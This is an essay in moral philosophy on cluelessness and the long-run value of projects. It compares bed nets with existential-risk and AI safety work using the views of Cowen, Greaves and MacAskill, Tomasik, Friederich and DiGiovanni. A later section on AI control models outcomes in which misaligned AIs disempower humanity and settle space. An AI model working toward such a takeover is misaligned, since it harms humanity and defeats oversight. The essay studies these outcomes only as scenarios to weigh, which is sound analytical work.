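In *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* (2006), the economist Tyler Cowen gives a different reason to act despite our ignorance of the far future. He starts with a suicide bomber who wants to set off a nuclear device in Manhattan. Stopping the bomber will change who is born, and one of those people may become another Hitler. We should obviously stop the bomber anyway, because millions of lives are at stake now and the far future is unpredictable either way.

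Cowen answers James Lenman, a philosopher who doubts that consequences can guide us when we can foresee so few of them. Lenman imagines commanders choosing between two beaches for the D-Day landings. They have no military reason to prefer either, but a dog will break its leg if they land at one. Given what else depends on the choice, the dog seems a very weak reason to land at the other beach.

Cowen explains this with what he calls the Principle of Roughness. If we judge Mozart and Beethoven to be roughly equal, finding one more short piano piece by Beethoven needn't change our minds, though finding fifty symphonies as good as his Fifth probably would. In the same way, a small benefit may not change a rough comparison, but a large one does. If landing at one beach would kill a hundred civilians and the commanders had no reason to prefer it, they should land at the other.

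The argument holds even when we are unsure of the size of the benefit. In another of Cowen's examples, a million children have smallpox and either of two remedies might cure anywhere from none of them to all of them. We should still use the remedy that looks slightly better. We also shouldn't care less about curing the children if the distant future suddenly becomes harder to predict, because that added uncertainty is present whether or not we cure them.

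Cowen's argument depends on the uncertainty being the same on both sides. If a and u are equal in expectation, V(a − u) is zero and only the near-term benefit s is left, so the argument holds whether V is 10¹⁴ or 10²⁴. But if a and u differ slightly, the size of V matters. The net increase in risk that would outweigh saving a million lives now is one in a hundred million if V is 10¹⁴, but only one in 10¹⁸ if V is 10²⁴. The same benefit can be large on one estimate of V and trivial on another, so we can no longer say that it stands out.

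Another of Cowen's examples is more convincing. Suppose the only difference the commanders know of between two beaches is that one would be better in a windstorm. They should choose that beach, even though windstorms are rare at that time of year. When everything else is equal, a little evidence about the most important consequence is enough to decide. A large V makes that kind of evidence more important, and it is usually the only kind available for existential risk projects, since most of their benefit isn't near-term. But the evidence has to concern a − u. A slight reason to think that a project lowers the risk supports the project unless there is a stronger reason to think that it raises the risk.

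Cowen also recommends modesty about methods. The best available political view might have a 2% chance of being right, while each of its rivals has 1.5%. We should act on the best view, but we should expect to be wrong. That advice is harder to follow if being wrong about an existential risk project might raise the risk than if it would only waste money.

### Can the estimate fall to 0.001 lives?

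Greaves and MacAskill make the strongest numerical claim for this position. They ask what someone would have to believe for AI safety work to save only 0.001 lives per $100, which is a twenty-fifth of what bed nets achieve. The future would have to contain only 10¹⁴ more people. The chance of an AI catastrophe would have to be 0.001%, and $1 billion of careful spending would have to remove only 0.001% of that risk. The sum is:

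10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁴ lives per $1 billion, or 0.001 lives per $100

Greaves and MacAskill regard this combination of beliefs as unreasonable. They then consider people who think the evidence is too weak to justify any single set of probabilities, and who use a range of sets instead. They don't think any reasonable range includes a set as pessimistic as this one, though they admit this is less clear than their claim about a single best estimate. DiGiovanni disagrees, and thinks our ignorance leaves room for much lower values.

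The calculation multiplies three positive numbers, so pessimistic inputs can make the estimate small but not negative. A side effect can take it far below 0.001 without any of those extreme assumptions. With the same 10¹⁴ people, Greaves and MacAskill's ordinary figures for AI give 100 lives saved per $100. If u is 1.1 times a, the result is a loss of ten lives per $100, even if the risk from AI is still 0.1% and the intended effect of the spending is as large as they suppose.

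To rule this out, Greaves and MacAskill would have to show that no reasonable person could think the effect ratio is above 1. They remark that success is more likely than making things worse, which is relevant but, as the earlier example showed, not enough to settle the question. They also say that their numbers are reasonable even after allowing for important considerations that nobody has thought of yet. That may be so, but the allowance doesn't appear in the calculation, so readers can't check its size. Their argument does succeed against someone who accepts that AI safety work lowers the risk on balance but thinks the reduction is too small to compete with bed nets.

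### When a possible harm is credible enough

Chappell's *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026) defends a general principle that would help here. He suggests that actions with good visible effects are more likely to be good than bad in the long run. We think a nuclear war is more likely to turn out badly than well, and Chappell thinks saving a life is more likely to turn out well, though the difference is less dramatic. The principle is only a default, and he expects many exceptions.

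A commenter replied that a nuclear war might leave the survivors more peaceful and better prepared, imagined an "Anti-Richard" who concludes that starting one would be good, and asked why we should trust Richard Chappell's judgement over Anti-Richard's. Chappell answered that no neutral procedure can choose between them, just as none can refute somebody who expects the future to be unlike the past, so we have to look at the reasons each of them gives. This seems right, and the reasons for expecting nuclear war to be harmful are much stronger. We know in detail how such a war would kill people and destroy institutions, while the idea that the survivors would be wiser rests mostly on hope.

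However, Chappell's principle supports funding bed nets more strongly than funding AI safety research. Bed nets visibly save children's lives. A grant for AI safety research may produce nothing visible for years except papers and salaries, and the claim that it lowers the risk of catastrophe is itself a prediction. An opposing prediction of the same kind therefore can't be dismissed the way Anti-Richard's hope can.

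The defenders are right that a bare possibility of harm doesn't cancel the case for a project. "It might backfire" is as weak an objection as the god who punishes everyone not named Carol. But a critic meets the defenders' own standard by explaining how the project would backfire, why that harm is likelier with the project than without it, and roughly how large it would be compared with the intended effect. The worry about asteroid deflection is of this kind, since it concerns a particular capability that a particular sort of person could misuse. Defenders can answer it only by estimating how likely that misuse is.

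Clear cases in which a newly discovered harm reverses the verdict may be rare. *What's the clearest example of a complex cluelessness sign flip*, a question put to DiGiovanni on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks for a case in which people's estimates fell in a narrow range on one side of zero and then, after they learned something new, in a narrow range on the other. The questioner thinks that stock examples such as rescuing Hitler as a child are cases of simple cluelessness. The questioner also suspects that early efforts to warn people about advanced AI don't qualify, because most of the people involved were never confident that the warnings would help. If clear cases are rare, that would weaken the idea that projects that look sound often turn out to be harmful. But if the people closest to a project were unsure from the start whether it would help, they weren't entitled to set u at zero.

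The defenders' standard also has a weakness, which is that nobody may have described a harmful mechanism either because none exists or because nobody has looked. People who propose a project usually spend much more effort working out how it will help than how it could do harm. Researchers can, however, count how often protective measures have made things worse, which they can't do for punishments by unknown gods. If similar projects backfired in one case out of ten, that would be a reason to put a probability on backfire even before anyone had explained how it would happen.

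## The view that no project is astronomically better than another

Greaves and MacAskill's estimate that AI safety work is about 4 × 10¹³ times better than bed nets leaves out the nets' long-run effects. Tomasik thinks ratios this large are almost never right, because bed nets could also slightly raise or lower the chance of an existential catastrophe. V multiplies that small change just as it multiplies the change made by a safety project.

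Beckstead (2013) makes a similar point about Bostrom's calculations in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*. The size of the future suggests that our long-run influence matters a great deal, but it doesn't show that work on a specific risk has more influence than better schools or better science, whose effects also spread. Bostrom replied that maxipok had never required the most direct methods, and that whether direct or indirect means reduce risk best is a separate question.

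### How the multiplier cancels

Suppose a donor can give $1,000 to either an extinction-risk project or a health charity. The extinction-risk project would lower the probability of catastrophe by 10⁻¹⁰, after subtracting its harmful side effects. The health charity would save a quarter of a life, as bed nets do at $4,000 per life, and its side effects would lower the probability of catastrophe by 10⁻¹². Both changes in probability are invented for this example.

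The long-run term is V × 10⁻¹⁰ for the project and V × 10⁻¹² for the charity. Dividing the first by the second gives 100, and V cancels. With the quarter of a life included, the totals are these:

| V, in lives | Extinction-risk project | Health charity | Ratio | Ratio if we ignore the charity's side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 1 | 0.26 | 4 | 4 |
| 10¹⁴ | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 40,000 |
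| 10¹⁶ | 1 million | 10,000 | 100 | 4 million |
| 10²⁴ | 100 trillion | 1 trillion | 100 | 400 trillion |

Once V is large, the true ratio stays at 100 no matter how many people live in the future. The ratio in the last column keeps growing only because it includes V for just one of the two projects.

### Razor-thin exactness

Tomasik was responding to the claim that work on the far future is 10³⁰ times as important as work on present problems. For these two uses of money, that claim would hold only if the health charity changed the probability of catastrophe by no more than 10⁻⁴⁰. Suppose that saving lives makes a country more stable, which lowers the risk by about 10⁻¹², but also speeds up dangerous technologies, which raises it by about as much. For the claim to hold, the two effects would have to match to within one part in 10²⁸. Tomasik calls this "razor-thin exactness" and thinks it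 almost impossible.

No such match is necessary if each side effect is minuscule, so Tomasik also has to assume that the side effects of ordinary spending aren't vastly smaller than the effects of targeted work. A rough calculation makes this plausible. The world produces about $100 trillion of goods and services a year. If everything people do with that money in one year changes the probability of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, in either direction, then an average $1,000 changes it by 10⁻¹⁴. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1,000 of AI safety work lowers the probability by 10⁻¹¹, a thousand times the average change. The same sum spent on the original asteroid survey lowered it by 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, half the average change.

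The tenth of a percentage point is a guess, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. But it would have to be too high by a factor of 10²⁷ to restore a gap of 10³⁰ between AI safety work and ordinary spending.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a group that studies how to reduce suffering, makes a related argument in its blog post *Uncertainty smooths out differences in impact*. This argument doesn't require an estimate of side effects. Suppose our best guess is that one project will spare a billion beings from suffering and another only a thousand. If we give the second a 10% chance of also sparing a billion, its expected total is about 100 million, a tenth of the first project's. The ratio would be the same if we replaced a billion with 10⁵⁰ for both projects. This resembles Chappell's argument that one credible high-stakes model is enough, except that it applies to the project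 that looked less important.

The 10% has to be a chance of doing good, though. If the second project has a 5% chance of sparing a billion beings and a 5% chance of harming a billion, its expected total is again 900. CLR's post accepts this, and says that a project whose good and bad effects cancel in expectation can be many orders of magnitude less effective than a reliably good one.

### From 1,000 to 147

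Tomasik illustrates the effect of counting everything with two imaginary charities that each have four kinds of effect. Charity A scores 1,000 per dollar on the most visible kind and charity B scores 1, so A looks a thousand times better. On the other three kinds, A scores 10, 40 and −20, while B scores 0.5, 6.5 and −1. The overall ratio is:

(1,000 + 10 + 40 − 20) / (1 + 0.5 + 6.5 − 1) = 1,030 / 7, or about 147

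Almost all of the change comes from charity B, whose side effects raise its total from 1 to 7, while A's side effects add only 3% to A's total. The gap shrinks because B's side effects are helpful on balance and large compared with its visible effect. If B's last score were −7.9 instead of −1, its total would be 0.1, and A would be 10,300 times better. Tomasik allows for such cases but regards them as exceptions, since few charities will have a total so close to zero.

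He estimates that most charities differ by at most 10 to 100 times, and that those in the same field probably differ by less than a factor of five. Some charities do harm of a similar magnitude. He means charities that most people would think potentially important, such as the better half of those registered in the United States. These figures are his judgement rather than measurements.

The view also concerns what one more donation would achieve. Keeping the lights on in the White House may be worth thousands of times more per dollar than most charity, but somebody already pays for it. An outstanding charity will usually attract other donors, so a gift to it partly replaces money that would have come anyway. Tomasik wrote in 2014 that research on controlling advanced AI had around $1 million a year in funding, which made the returns look huge. He predicted that they would look smaller once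 larger funders arrived, and in 2017 he added that this had largely come true. He grants that early work may be very valuable if it brings in the larger funders.

Finally, the estimates measure expected value, as someone would judge it after studying the charities for many years. Actual results can differ far more between charities. If charities bought lottery tickets, the winners would do a million times better than the losers, but no donor could have picked the winners beforehand.

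Even a charity with a useless product can have sizeable effects. Homeopaths Without Borders provides remedies that have no medical effect beyond placebo. Suppose that 5% of its donors would otherwise have given to a charity like Oxfam, and that each dollar it receives pays for enough fundraising to bring in another. A donation to the homeopaths then does 5% as much harm as a donation to Oxfam does good, just by diverting other donations. The effects are opposite, but they differ in size by only a factor of 20.

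Eight years after writing the essay, Tomasik still thought it basically correct. He stressed that it concerns the size of charities' effects, not whether those effects are good or bad, and he expects many randomly chosen charities to do net harm. He also said the argument works best if many parts of society will shape the future. Someone who thinks a small, identifiable group will have far more influence than everybody else can expect somewhat larger gaps between charities.

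### Do side effects add or multiply?

In the four-part example, Tomasik adds the effects. *Why Charities Might Differ in Effectiveness by Many Orders of Magnitude* (2014), by Ben of the blog Philosophy for Programmers, argues that some of them should be multiplied. Ben simulated charities with ten qualities, each a random number between 0 and 10. Nearly all the sums were close to 50, but the products differed by many orders of magnitude. A charity that scores 8 on every quality has four times the sum of one that scores 2 on every quality, but about a million times the product.

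Ben then writes a charity's total impact as D × F, where D is its direct effect and F stands for its side effects. If F doesn't depend on D and has the same expected value for two charities, a thousandfold difference in D makes a thousandfold difference in total impact.

Tomasik, commenting on the post, agreed that a charity's abilities can multiply, since one organisation can have twice the intelligence or work ethic of another. But he argued that its effects on the world practically add rather than multiply, because each is small compared with the world as it already is. He wrote, "No charity can double the amount of peace in the world." Suppose the value of the world is its level of peace times its level of philosophical progress, and both stand at 100. A charity that raises each by 0.01 adds 1 through peace, 1 through philosophy and 0.0001 through the two combined. The combined effect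 could matter only if a charity made a large difference to the total.

Ben answered that side effects grow with direct effects, since handing out twice as many bed nets should add twice as many years of schooling. That seems right for two charities that hand out nets at different costs, and it is consistent with Tomasik's algebra. Tomasik pointed to other side effects, such as training staff, doing research and cultivating donors, which won't be a thousand times larger at the better charity. People also move between organisations. If one in 25 of the people who hear from a small animal sanctuary later joins a larger group, and that group is at worst a tenth as good as the best animal charity, then this route alone gives the sanctuary at least 1/250 of the best charity's effect.

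Another commenter, Gina, objected that those people might have found a better charity if the sanctuary had never existed. She also thought that a charity worth −5 and one worth +400 were vastly different, even though the second number is only 80 times the first in absolute value. Tomasik accepted that the sanctuary might do net harm by drawing talented people away from better work.

Ben's model allows large gaps between projects, but the size of the future doesn't produce them. Suppose a health charity saves D lives and each life saved changes the probability of catastrophe by F. Its long-run term is then V × D × F, where V is the size of the future. If another charity saves a thousand times as many lives of the same kind, its long-run term is a thousand times as large, whether V is 10¹⁴ or 10²⁴. A gap of 10³⁰ would have to come from differences in D or F.

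### Can the expected side effect be zero?

A defender of astronomical ratios can also reply that we have simple cluelessness about an ordinary charity's remote effects, so those effects contribute "precisely zero" to its expected value (Greaves's phrase, quoted by Friederich). On this view, the health charity is worth only a quarter of a life, and the growing ratio in the last column of the table is correct.

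Tomasik answers that an estimate of zero is unlikely to remain zero after much study. In his companion essay, *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World* (2013), he imagines his younger self claiming that safer seat belts are good because they prevent injuries and everything else cancels out. The older Tomasik points out that the survivors will eat many chickens and fish, so the younger one decides that seat belts are bad and that everything else cancels out. He changes his mind again when he hears that more driving means more car parks, which leave less room for wild animals that would have suffered. He then reverses his verdict once more because car emissions contribute to climate change, which might make the world less stable. His verdict at each stage depends on which effects he has considered so far. Tomasik's argument requires only that the remaining effects don't cancel exactly.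 Whether many small effects tend to offset one another statistically is a separate question.

Researchers have already found reasons to think that bed nets could raise or lower the risk of extinction. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) reviews the evidence on whether saving children makes the population larger. Some studies find that parents respond by having fewer children, which offsets the lives saved, while others find that births fall by less than the number of deaths prevented. A larger population puts more strain on the environment but also tends to produce more inventions. Mogensen concludes that we know neither the sign nor the size of the effect on the risk of extinction.

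Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, extend the idea to economic growth, education and norms of tolerance. Faster growth, for example, could help or harm the far future, and they think the arguments on the two sides "probably do not net out to exact neutrality". Nearly everything people do affects one of these variables a little. They find this argument suggestive but inconclusive, because an ordinary choice may have very little effect on growth, and growth may have little effect on the far future.

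Friederich thinks "precisely zero" is too strict a test even for simple cluelessness. Helping an old lady across the road makes it slightly more likely that you will one day be her friend, so the probabilities aren't exactly equal. He suggests asking instead whether we have any reason to expect one action's unforeseeable consequences to be substantially better. But whether a difference in probability is substantial depends on V. If V is 10²⁴, a difference of 10⁻¹⁸ in the probability of catastrophe is worth a million lives, so even a weak reason may justify expecting a substantial difference.

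Tomasik's answer works for people who have studied a charity, but less well for a donor who has to decide today. He imagines a charity X with an expected value of exactly zero and a charity Y with an expected value of 1,000. Further study would almost certainly move X's expected value away from zero, but it would be as likely to show that X does harm as good. So anyone who has to give now should prefer Y "to an infinite degree". Expecting the ratio to shrink with more research is no reason to give to X in the meantime.

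### Choosing between bed nets and extinction-risk work

A donor who agrees with Tomasik may still give everything to extinction-risk work, because the choice is easy if that work is 100 times, or even ten times, better than bed nets. CLR's post notes that someone with ten years to improve the world could spend eight of them looking for a project ten times as good as their usual work, and still achieve twice as much in the remaining two years as they would have in ten years of their usual work.

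The factor of 100 has to come from evidence about how much each option changes the probability of catastrophe, not from the size of the future. It shrinks quickly if the donor is unsure whether the extinction-risk project lowers that probability or raises it. Suppose the project will change the probability by 10⁻¹⁰ in one direction or the other. If the donor is 60% confident that the change will be a reduction, the expected reduction is 2 × 10⁻¹¹, which is 20 times the health charity's. At 50.5%, the expected reduction is 10⁻¹², and the two options are equal apart from the quarter of a life that the health charity saves now. If the donor's confidence is any lower, the health charity is the better choice.

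If the donor instead expects bed nets to have no long-run effect on balance, 50.5% confidence is enough to favour the project once V exceeds 250 billion lives. V then matters to the choice, but only if the project lowers the risk in expectation.

The ratio affects how much to spend as well as what to spend it on. According to Greaves and Tarsney, some longtermists think that the best long-term projects beat the best near-term ones by 10 to 1 or less, and others by 10,000 to 1 or more. If the world now spends $1 billion a year on reducing existential risk and each doubling brings the same further benefit, they calculate that the best level of spending is below 1% of the world's output at 10 to 1 and about 71% at 10,000 to 1.

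Smaller decisions can also depend on how much more good one charity does per dollar than another. Tomasik imagines a fundraiser who can raise either $500 from people who wouldn't otherwise have given to charity or $600 from people who already support other charities. If those charities do a tenth as much good per dollar as the fundraiser's, the $600 does as much net good as $540 from new donors, so the fundraiser should choose the $600. If they do a fifth as much good, the figure falls to $480, and the new donors are the better choice. If they do harm on balance, the figure is more than $600.

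## The view that the ratio cannot be shown to favour acting

The donor who was 60% confident that an extinction-risk project would lower the probability of catastrophe needs a basis for that figure, and two writers doubt that anyone has one for most work on existential risk. Friederich thinks that any project reliable enough to lower the risk will probably have other reliable effects that could raise it. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that we know too little about possible futures to say whether a project is better than doing nothing. Both claim only that we can't show u to be smaller than a, not that it is larger.

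### Sensitive and insensitive causes

Pressing a light switch turns on a lamp in almost any circumstances, so Friederich, following the philosopher David Lewis, calls it an insensitive cause. A cause is sensitive if small changes in the circumstances would have broken its link to the effect. In Friederich's example, helping a stranger across the road delays traffic, which leads two people to meet and have a child, Max. Max wouldn't exist without the help, but the help is a sensitive cause because he also wouldn't exist if any of countless other people had travelled a little faster that day.

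Friederich thinks it is arbitrary to single out one of those people as the cause of Max, and nobody could have predicted or controlled the result. Effects like this leave us with simple cluelessness, and we can ignore them. Complex cluelessness usually comes from insensitive causes. A couple deciding whether to have children know that children often give parents a sense of purpose and often bring money worries. Both effects are common enough to count as reasons, but the couple may have no idea how to weigh them against each other. Insensitive causes can also leave us with simple cluelessness. A traveller at an unmarked fork may know that one road leads to the harbour and the other doesn't. Her choice will reliably decide whether she catches her boat, but she has no reason to prefer either road.

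Anyone who wants to improve the far future can only start a chain of events now and hope it leads where they intend. They therefore have to rely on insensitive causes, which have their intended effect under a wide range of conditions. Friederich doubts that a medieval peasant could have found any such cause. He allows that people today may be better placed if the risk of extinction is unusually high now, or if advanced AI will soon lock in humanity's values for millions of years.

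However, the same action usually starts several reliable chains. Research on reflecting sunlight away from the Earth could help to cool the planet, but it could also weaken governments' resolve to cut emissions, and neither effect depends on a coincidence. Friederich gives similar examples from nuclear disarmament, pathogen research and AI development, and finds it "surprisingly hard" to think of projects that escape this problem. If a project could backfire only through a coincidence like Max's birth, we could set *u* at zero. Friederich argues that people with enough leverage to make *a* large usually have enough to make *u* large as well. He supports this with examples, which don't establish how often the harmful chain is as strong as the helpful one.

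### Checking side effects one at a time

Greaves thinks that we face complex cluelessness about bed nets too. Friederich splits this worry into three. The first is that saving lives could lead to overpopulation and ecological collapse, as William Vogt warned in 1948 and Paul Ehrlich in 1968. Since then, life expectancy has risen, extreme poverty and child mortality have fallen, and nothing on the scale they predicted has happened. The second is that a particular charity could do systematic damage where it works. Researchers can look for such damage, and the charity evaluator GiveWell did so for the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out nets. It asked whether the nets make mosquitoes resistant to insecticide, undercut local sellers, cause unfairness within villages or draw skilled workers away from more urgent jobs, and concluded that none of these was likely to outweigh the benefits.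 The third is that one of the children saved could grow up to be a brutal military leader. That would take a long series of coincidences, so Friederich counts it as simple cluelessness.

Long-term projects are much harder to check in this way. A bed-net charity has years of past work to examine, but nobody has a record of extinctions that a grant caused or prevented. Experiments can also cause the harm they are meant to measure. For example, some people worry that research on reflecting sunlight weakens the resolve to cut emissions, and even a small trial might have that effect.

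The contrast between the two kinds of project is less sharp when V is large. GiveWell compared the side effects of nets with the good they do now, but it didn't measure how nets affect the probability of an existential catastrophe. If V is 10¹⁶, a change of one in 10¹⁶ in that probability matters as much as a life saved today, and decades of figures on poverty and child mortality couldn't reveal a change that small. Friederich gives good reason to think that nets help people in the near term and won't cause the collapse that Ehrlich feared, but he doesn't establish whether their long-run effect is good or bad. The evidence is therefore better for nets if we set astronomical values of V aside, but anyone who accepts those values should worry about both kinds of project.

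### Futures we can barely describe

DiGiovanni starts from what he calls unawareness. Many possible consequences of our actions have never occurred to us, and we can describe the others only in outline. "Misaligned AI takes over", for example, covers both an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips and one that leaves humanity 1% of the reachable universe. Those futures differ enormously in value, and nobody knows how much weight to give each. The futures nobody has thought of go into a further category, the catch-all.

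To learn about the catch-all from the possibilities we have already discovered, we would have to correct for bias in how we discovered them. Suppose someone who campaigns for the welfare of AI systems realises that public sympathy for AIs could help a hostile one gain power. Whether the campaigner should now expect more undiscovered harms of this sort depends on how they come across ideas. People who are keen to act may notice mainly the reasons for acting, while nervous people may notice mainly the dangers. DiGiovanni thinks we can't tell which bias is stronger, so we can't correct for it.

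Dividing the possible futures into finer categories doesn't help much, because the number of categories grows too fast. Ten yes-or-no questions about the future produce 1,024 categories. We would have to estimate a probability and a value for each one, and each would still contain possibilities no one has imagined.

DiGiovanni then separates two conditions that a project has to meet, crediting the distinction to Anni Leskelä. A project has outcome robustness if moving the world in the intended direction would be good on balance. It has implementation robustness if it moves the world in that direction without doing greater harm along the way. In the formula V(a − u), implementation robustness concerns whether a exceeds u, and outcome robustness concerns whether V is positive. We have assumed that V is positive, which is reasonable for extinction if most future lives would be good. This is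 less obvious for an AI takeover, because the AIs might build a civilisation of their own, whose value might be higher or lower than that of the human one it replaced.

### A worked estimate for AI control

DiGiovanni applies this to AI control, which is research on preventing AI systems from doing serious harm even if they try to. He assumes that the project matters mainly through its effect on which of four outcomes becomes permanent. For each one he gives a range for how much the project changes its probability and a range for how good it would be:

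| Long-run outcome | Change in probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue: AIs that have disempowered humanity settle space | −0.02 to 0.01 | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent: relatively kind humans settle space | −0.005 to 0.01 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Malevolent: relatively cruel humans settle space | whatever makes the four changes add up to zero | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Other: everything else | −0.021 to 0.026 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

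A change of −0.02 means the probability falls by two percentage points. The Rogue outcome sets the units of value, and DiGiovanni defines its value as lying between 0 and 1. The other ranges reflect particular doubts, such as whether kind humans might be unusually stubborn about moral questions, or whether aliens might settle space if nobody from Earth does.

The value of the project is each change in probability multiplied by the value of that outcome, added up over all four. DiGiovanni picks pairs of cases from within the ranges. In his first pair, the only difference is whether a Benevolent future is worth 2.0 or 0.2:

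| Outcome | Change in probability | Value, case 1 | Product | Value, case 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue | −0.020 | 0.7 | −0.0140 | 0.7 | −0.0140 |
| Benevolent | +0.010 | 2.0 | +0.0200 | 0.2 | +0.0020 |
| Malevolent | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.0002 | −0.2 | −0.0002 |
| Other | +0.009 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | | +0.0058 | | −0.0122 |

In both cases, the project succeeds in making an AI takeover two percentage points less likely. Whether that does good depends on the futures that replace the takeover, which are worth 0.99 on average in case 1 and 0.09 in case 2, compared with 0.7 for the takeover itself in both. With the other numbers fixed, the project does good only if a Benevolent future is worth more than 1.42.

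The second pair of cases differs in whether the project has its intended effect. A Rogue future is now worth 0, a Benevolent one 0.6, a Malevolent one −0.1 and Other 0.5. In both cases the project raises the probability of Benevolent by 0.010 and that of Malevolent by 0.005. If it also lowers Rogue by 0.005 and Other by 0.010, the total is +0.0005. In an ordinary backfire, the project instead makes the takeover more likely. If it raises Rogue by 0.005 and lowers Other by 0.020, the total is −0.0045.

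A third pair of cases is for people who are sure that control research works and that kind humans are better than rogue AIs. In both cases, the project lowers the probability of a Rogue future by 0.002, and a Benevolent future is worth 0.6 while a Rogue one is worth 0.1. If all of that 0.002 goes to Benevolent, expected value changes by +0.0010. If four-fifths goes to Other, which is worth −0.2, and the rest to Benevolent, it changes by about −0.0003.

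These changes in probability are very large for a single project. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 billion of AI safety work lowers the risk by 0.00001, which is 1/2,000 of the two percentage points in the first pair. But dividing every change by 2,000 would only divide the totals by 2,000, not change their signs. Multiplying the values by the number of people who might live in the future wouldn't change the signs either.

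### Why DiGiovanni refuses to average

DiGiovanni objects to averaging the two cases in each pair, because we have no grounds for choosing the weights and the result depends on them. With equal weights, the first pair comes to −0.0032 and the project looks harmful, while someone who thinks case 1 is three times as likely as case 2 gets +0.0013 and should support it. He thinks our evidence doesn't favour any single figure within the ranges, so there is no correct one to find by thinking harder. He therefore compares options by a strict rule from the theory of imprecise probabilities, under which one option is better than another only if it does better on every reasonable set of numbers. AI control does better than doing nothing on some sets and worse on others, so we can't say that it is better or worse. The two aren't equal either. If they were, a small extra benefit would make AI control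 better, but adding 0.001 to both totals in the first pair gives +0.0068 and −0.0112, which still have opposite signs. DiGiovanni concludes that we should suspend judgement about which option does more good.

The rule has some odd consequences, which DiGiovanni points out himself. Suppose one project would save between 1 and 2 lives, depending on which numbers we use, and another would do anything from killing 5 people to saving 10. The first is better than doing nothing on every set of numbers, and the second isn't. Yet under the rule we have no reason to prefer the first project to the second, because on some sets of numbers the second saves more lives.

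### Doing nothing has side effects too

*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sums up the argument and answers a dozen objections to it. Two months later, the Effective Altruism Forum held an essay competition to find better objections, which drew 76 entries (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*). The three judges, including DiGiovanni, awarded the ordinary prizes but not a special prize of up to $50,000. They saw promise in the winning essays but hadn't significantly changed their minds.

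One reply is that nobody can escape unknown side effects by declining to act. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* points out that "doing nothing" is also doing something, though its direct impact is relatively small. A donor who turns down the AI project will spend the money on something else or leave it in a bank, and either could affect the risk of catastrophe. DiGiovanni accepts this and says he isn't giving inaction any special status. Other critics go further and say that two options can never be incomparable, because we always have to choose one. DiGiovanni answers that being forced to choose doesn't give us a reason for either choice. That seems right, since a game-show contestant who has to pick one of two sealed boxes doesn't thereby learn what is inside them.

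The reply does succeed against anyone who uses the argument to oppose existential risk projects, because if we can't say that funding AI control does more good than not funding it, we also can't say that it does less.

*A case for ignoring unawareness* concludes that we lose nothing by assuming that the argument is wrong, because if it is right, we seem to have no good reason to choose anything. DiGiovanni replies that the argument concerns only impartial comparisons of total consequences. Other moral reasons, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide us when such comparisons can't. Someone who assumes that the argument is wrong might override those reasons without good reason.

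Near-term benefits might also decide the matter if we may set aside the effects we are clueless about. Philosophers call this bracketing. In the formula s + V(a − u), it would remove the long-run term and leave s, which would favour bed nets over AI control. Aldred and Tremlett list a defence of one version as one of two essays that shared second prize. Its author, who wrote as Impartial Partially, holds that we should prefer one act to another if it is better for someone and not worse for anyone. One judge found the reasoning attractive but doubted it would help in practice, because bed nets seem good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

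### Are the ranges too wide?

The estimate depends entirely on its ranges, and with different ones the project could come out ahead every time. DiGiovanni says his numbers are "pulled out of thin air", but he thinks this supports his argument, because nobody has better ones. He argues that if a range is arbitrary, replacing it with a single number is even more arbitrary.

That answer works well against someone who wants to use a single number, but less well against someone who gives reasons for a narrower range. Under DiGiovanni's rule, we cannot call a project better than nothing if it does harm on even one reasonable set of numbers, so a defender has to rule out every such set. Much therefore depends on what counts as reasonable, and the estimate includes no test for that. Greaves and MacAskill think no reasonable set puts the value of AI safety work as low as 0.001 lives per $100, while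 DiGiovanni includes sets on which it does harm.

Chappell makes a related complaint in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*. It is easy to show that a question is difficult, but being clueless about it, in the philosophical sense, means that nobody could realistically form a reasonable judgement, however carefully they investigated. Chappell thinks it is much too early to conclude that.

Another objection is that the argument would also apply to ordinary life. We don't know every consequence of taking a new job or crossing a road, yet we make reasonable decisions about both. DiGiovanni replies that unawareness matters only when the answer depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. He thinks it does for the far future, because we understand the mechanisms much less well and have more often discovered that we were wrong about whether an action would help or harm.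 The first reason is strong, but the second is open to dispute, since clear cases of such reversals may be rare.

### Can weak evidence tip the balance?

Critics also argue that our intuitions about which projects help need only be slightly better than chance. The donor's choice between bed nets and extinction-risk work gives this some support, since 50.5% confidence that the extinction-risk project helps could be enough to favour it when V is large.

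DiGiovanni answers that we have no direct evidence that such intuitions are better than chance. People's success at forecasting events a few years ahead counts slightly in their favour, but our ideas about the far future may reflect what we happen to find interesting, and there are far more consequences to weigh than in short-term forecasting. He thinks it is unclear how these considerations balance. It is hard to see how anybody could test whether the intuitions beat chance, because we would need about 10,000 predictions with known results to tell a 51% success rate from guessing, and no prediction about the far future has a known result yet.

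He responds similarly to people who assume that the unknown good and bad effects cancel out. Like Tomasik, he sees no reason to expect them to balance exactly. He adds that discovering one new effect should change what we expect of the rest and upset any balance there was.

A more practical objection is that people who act on their best guesses do better. *The Learning Trap*, one of the competition entries, tries to test this without relying on intuitions, by simulating agents who follow their best guesses and agents who respect incomparability. DiGiovanni's reply to the general objection is that any standard of "better" either assumes precise probabilities or amounts to maximising expected value, which is what the two sides disagree about. A simulation faces this difficulty too, because whoever writes it has to decide how often each kind of surprise occurs.

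Some critics would keep the ranges and relax the rule for comparing them. Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, suggests that one option can be better than another to a degree. According to the judges' comments in Aldred and Tremlett, one of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of the two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. If a project's value runs from −1 to +9 and doing nothing is worth exactly 0, the midpoints differ by 4 and the half-widths add up to 5, so the project scores 0.8. A project running from −9 to +1 scores −0.8. DiGiovanni's rule ignores this real difference and treats both projects as incomparable with doing nothing.

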